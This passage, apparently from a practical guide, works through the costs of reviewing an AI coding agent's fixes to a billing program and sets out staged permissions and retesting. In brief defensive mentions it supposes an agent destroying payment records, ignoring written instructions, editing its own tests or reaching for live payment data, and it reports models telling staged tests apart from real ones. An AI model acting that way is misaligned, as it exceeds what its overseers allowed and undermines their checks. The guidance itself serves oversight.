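The cost of a mistake matters as much as how often the agent makes one. Suppose a person charges $400 for a job. An agent does it for $20, and an engineer reviews the result for another $60. The agent's work is acceptable 85% of the time. Review catches 90% of the unacceptable work, which a person then redoes for $400. Assume for now that people's own work is faultless and that reviewers never reject good work.

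Let D be the average cost of an escaped defect, including the cost of finding and repairing it. The expected cost of each job is:

- by hand: $400
- agent without review: 20 + 0.15D
- agent with review: 20 + 60 + (0.15 × 0.90 × 400) + (0.15 × 0.10 × D) = 134 + 0.015D

Review is worth its cost when 134 + 0.015D is less than 20 + 0.15D. This simplifies to 0.135D > 114, so D must be above about $840. That threshold is the cost of catching and fixing one fault. Reviewing 1,000 jobs costs $60,000 and catches 135 faults, or about $444 per fault, and redoing the job costs another $400, for a total of about $844.

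Doing the job by hand becomes cheapest when 134 + 0.015D is more than 400, or when D is above about $17,700. With review, the agent saves $266 a job before counting escaped defects. About one job in 67 has an escaped defect, so the agent saves roughly $17,700 for each defect that escapes.

| Cost of an escaped defect | Agent without review | Agent with review | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $95 | $142 | $400 |
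| $2,000 | $320 | $164 | $400 |
| $10,000 | $1,520 | $284 | $400 |
| $30,000 | $4,520 | $584 | $400 |

A misaligned logo on an invoice might cost less than $840 to correct, so the team could accept the model's fix without reading it. A wrong tax total on thousands of invoices could easily cost more than $17,700, in which case an engineer should do the work.

### Changing the inputs

For other figures, let H be the cost of a person's work, A the agent's cost and R the cost of review. Let b be the share of the agent's work that is bad, and c the share of faults that review catches. Then review pays when

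D > H + R/(bc)

and doing the job by hand is cheaper than using the agent with review when

D > (H(1 − bc) − A − R)/(b(1 − c))

Changing one input at a time gives these limits:

| Change | Review pays above | By hand pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $840 | $17,700 |
| 95% of the agent's work is acceptable | $1,730 | $60,400 |
| 59% of the agent's work is acceptable | $560 | $4,200 |
| Review catches 60% of faults | $1,070 | $4,700 |
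| Review costs $200 | $1,880 | $8,400 |
| A person's work costs $2,000 | $2,440 | $110,000 |
| Caught faults cost $50 to correct | $490 | $20,900 |

The 59% is the adjusted share of test-passing patches that maintainers accepted in METR's study. Those patches came from models released by September 2025, so the team should replace the 59% with a figure from its own trial.

If too little of an agent's work is acceptable, using it with review is no longer worthwhile. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5's work matched a professional's 15.8% of the time. At that rate, using the agent with review would cost $383 a job, not counting the cost of defects that reviewers miss, because people would have to redo most of the jobs. Opus 4.8's rate was 8.3%, which would raise the cost to $410, more than doing every job by hand.

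Good automated tests make a model's code less work to review and help catch more faults, though only faults of the kinds they cover. Willison (2025) thinks he may find models more useful than many other programmers do because nearly all of his code has such tests. If a model writes convoluted code that works, he can have it tidy the code and use the tests to check that it still works.

The assumption that reviewers never reject good work favours the agent. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. If the team's reviewers rejected good work as often, and people redid every rejected job from scratch, review would pay only above about $1,650, and doing the work by hand would pay above about $10,500.

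Assuming that people make no mistakes has the opposite effect. If 2% of jobs done by hand contain an escaped defect, doing a job by hand costs 400 + 0.02D. The agent with review costs 134 + 0.0177D, because people also make mistakes when they redo its rejected jobs, so it is cheaper whatever a defect costs. When mistakes are costly, the team should therefore compare reviewed agent work with reviewed human work. Suppose people get 5% of jobs wrong, review catches 90% of their defects, and redone work is sound in both options. Reviewed human work then costs 478 + 0.005D and is cheaper than the agent when D is above about $34,400.

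The inputs are also uncertain. If the 85% comes from a trial of 50 reports, the true rate could be from about 75% to 95%. The limit above which review pays would then be between about $670 and $1,730, which is precise enough for most decisions. But the limit above which doing the work by hand pays could be anywhere from $9,200 to $60,400.

Few teams know what share of faults their reviewers catch. The billing team could measure this by secretly adding some fixes with known faults to those awaiting review. If reviewers caught 18 of 20, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Someone would then have to remove the faulty fixes before they reached the live program.

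### Where averages fail

A rare disaster can cost more than the agent saves and still not appear in any trial. Suppose the agent destroys payment records while preparing one report in 2,000, at a cost of $1 million. This adds $500 to the average cost of a report, more than the cost of preparing one by hand. A trial of 50 reports would have a 97.5% chance of including no such case. Even a full year of 480 reports would have a 79% chance of including none, so the agent would appear to save money in about four years out of five. In the other year, the loss might put a small company out of business, a risk that the average cost doesn't reflect.

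Reviewers may also miss the worst faults more often than the trivial ones. Suppose 14 faults in 15 cost $500 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $7,100, and under the rule the agent with review would cost about $240 a job. But if reviewers catch 95% of the small faults and only 20% of the large ones, they still catch 90% of faults overall, while the true cost is about $940 a job, more than twice the cost of doing it by hand. The team should therefore run the calculation separately for each kind of harm, using the catch rate for that kind.

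The rule doesn't suit irreversible actions, because it depends on someone catching a fault and redoing the job before the fault does damage. Once an agent has emailed a customer or paid a refund, a reviewer can find the mistake but can't undo it. The team can separate preparing an action from carrying it out. For example, the agent could prepare a batch of refunds, and a person could release it after comparing the total with the month's complaints. For deleted records, a backup that the agent can't reach gives the same protection with less effort, provided that the team has practised restoring it.

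A team can't always check an agent's work. If nobody on the billing team understands a foreign tax rule, an engineer may approve the agent's interpretation because it sounds reasonable. Review then costs $60 and catches almost nothing. If it catches nothing and the other figures stay the same, the agent is cheaper than a person only when a mistake costs less than about $2,500. This limit also assumes that 85% of the work is acceptable, which nobody can measure without checking the work.

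Giving the job to an employee may not help, because an engineer on the team might be no better than the agent at interpreting the rule. The team could check the agent's results against sample invoices from an accountant, as suggested earlier for the tax project. If no such check is available and a mistake would be expensive, the team should give the job to someone with a record of getting such rules right.

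### Starting with narrow permissions

At first, the billing team can let the agent propose fixes and nothing more. It works on a copy of the program with invented customers, and an engineer reads every fix. The team can then widen its permissions for one kind of report at a time:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose fixes | Every fix |
| 2 | Put fixes to wording and layout into the program once the tests pass | A random fifth of those fixes, and every other fix |
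| 3 | Do the same for calculations that the old program can confirm | A random fifth of the fixes in both groups, and every fix involving dates or tax exemptions |
| At every stage | Never send invoices, delete records, make payments or edit its own tests | A person carries out these actions |

The harness should enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore a written instruction but can't use a password it doesn't have.

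The cost rule also gives the length of record the team needs before it stops reading every fix. Skipping review saves R on each job, but it lets through faults that would have been cheaper to catch. It pays while

b < R/(c(D − H))

If an escaped defect costs $1,000, this limit is 60/(0.9 × 600), or about 11%. Twenty-seven fixes in a row without a fault would be good evidence that the agent's fault rate is below that, by the same 3/N rule as for random tests. If a defect costs $5,000, the limit is about 1.4%, and the team would need about 207 faultless fixes in a row, which would take more than five months even if all forty monthly reports were of that kind.

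The record should come from real work, and the team has to give faults time to appear. The team learns little from a fix accepted yesterday, and one that affects annual invoices may look sound for months. Tests the team stages can also give the wrong impression. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

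Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI has partly automated the production of its basic charts. A bad chart is easy to spot and redo, so it was reasonable to hand this step to the model once it usually got it right, though that standard would be far too low for tax calculations.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of a benchmark, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. The team at Cognition, a software company, first suspected a bug, and accepted the result after it saw similar results in its own use. One employee then left the model working on tasks for eight hours while he slept. This is a customer story on the vendor's website, so it isn't evidence of how often overnight runs like this succeed, but checking a surprising score against one's own work is a good habit.

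After the team stops reading every fix, reading a random fifth costs an average of $12 per fix and gives some warning if quality falls, but the warning can be slow. If the agent's fault rate jumped to 10%, reviewers reading eight fixes a month would have about a 47% chance of finding no fault in the first month and about a 10% chance of finding none in three months. The team should also record every fault that customers report and trace it to the fix that caused it.

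The team should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw a permission. One serious failure, such as an attempt to reach live payment records, should be enough, but one layout mistake shouldn't be, because the team already accepted that there would be a few when it gave the permission.

### Testing again after a change

A record applies to the model and harness that produced it. In April 2026, a fault in Claude Code reduced the quality of work from both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 for several days, according to Hua. A team that tested only when it chose a new model could have missed the fault. It is safer to run a small, fixed set of old reports every week as well as after each known change.

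Microsoft recommends starting with five to ten scenarios from everyday work, excluding any so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails. Ten scenarios are enough to reveal a collapse in performance but too few to reliably detect a moderate decline. If an agent's success rate fell from 90% to 70%, it would still pass at least nine of the ten about 15% of the time. An agent whose success rate was still 90% would pass seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so a team should repeat the test before acting on a bad result.

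The makers of the web toolkit Ruby on Rails test new models on their own benchmark, with three attempts at each task. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security tester's report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in it. Fable 5.1 also cost about half as much to run. It completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs and fewer in the official one, which the makers blamed on bad luck. But the preliminary runs could equally have been lucky, and combining both sets would give a better estimate than either alone.

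The model doing the work can also change without the team choosing to switch. When Fable 5 was suspended, its users had to switch to another model within a day. Even when it was available, Fable 5 sometimes refused a request for safety reasons and passed the work to Opus 4.8. This happened in about one in five runs on a benchmark that Hua cites. The billing team should record which model did each job and test a fallback model in advance. Any model without its own record should start at stage 1.

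At the rates above, testing a replacement model on 30 old reports would cost $2,400 ($600 for the agent and $1,800 for review), the same as reviewing one month's forty fixes. Some of the 30 should be reports that the team now keeps for its engineers, such as those about dates and tax exemptions. Hua found no sign that developers gave newer models harder work after an upgrade, so a team that tests a new model only on the old one's usual jobs may never learn what else it can do.
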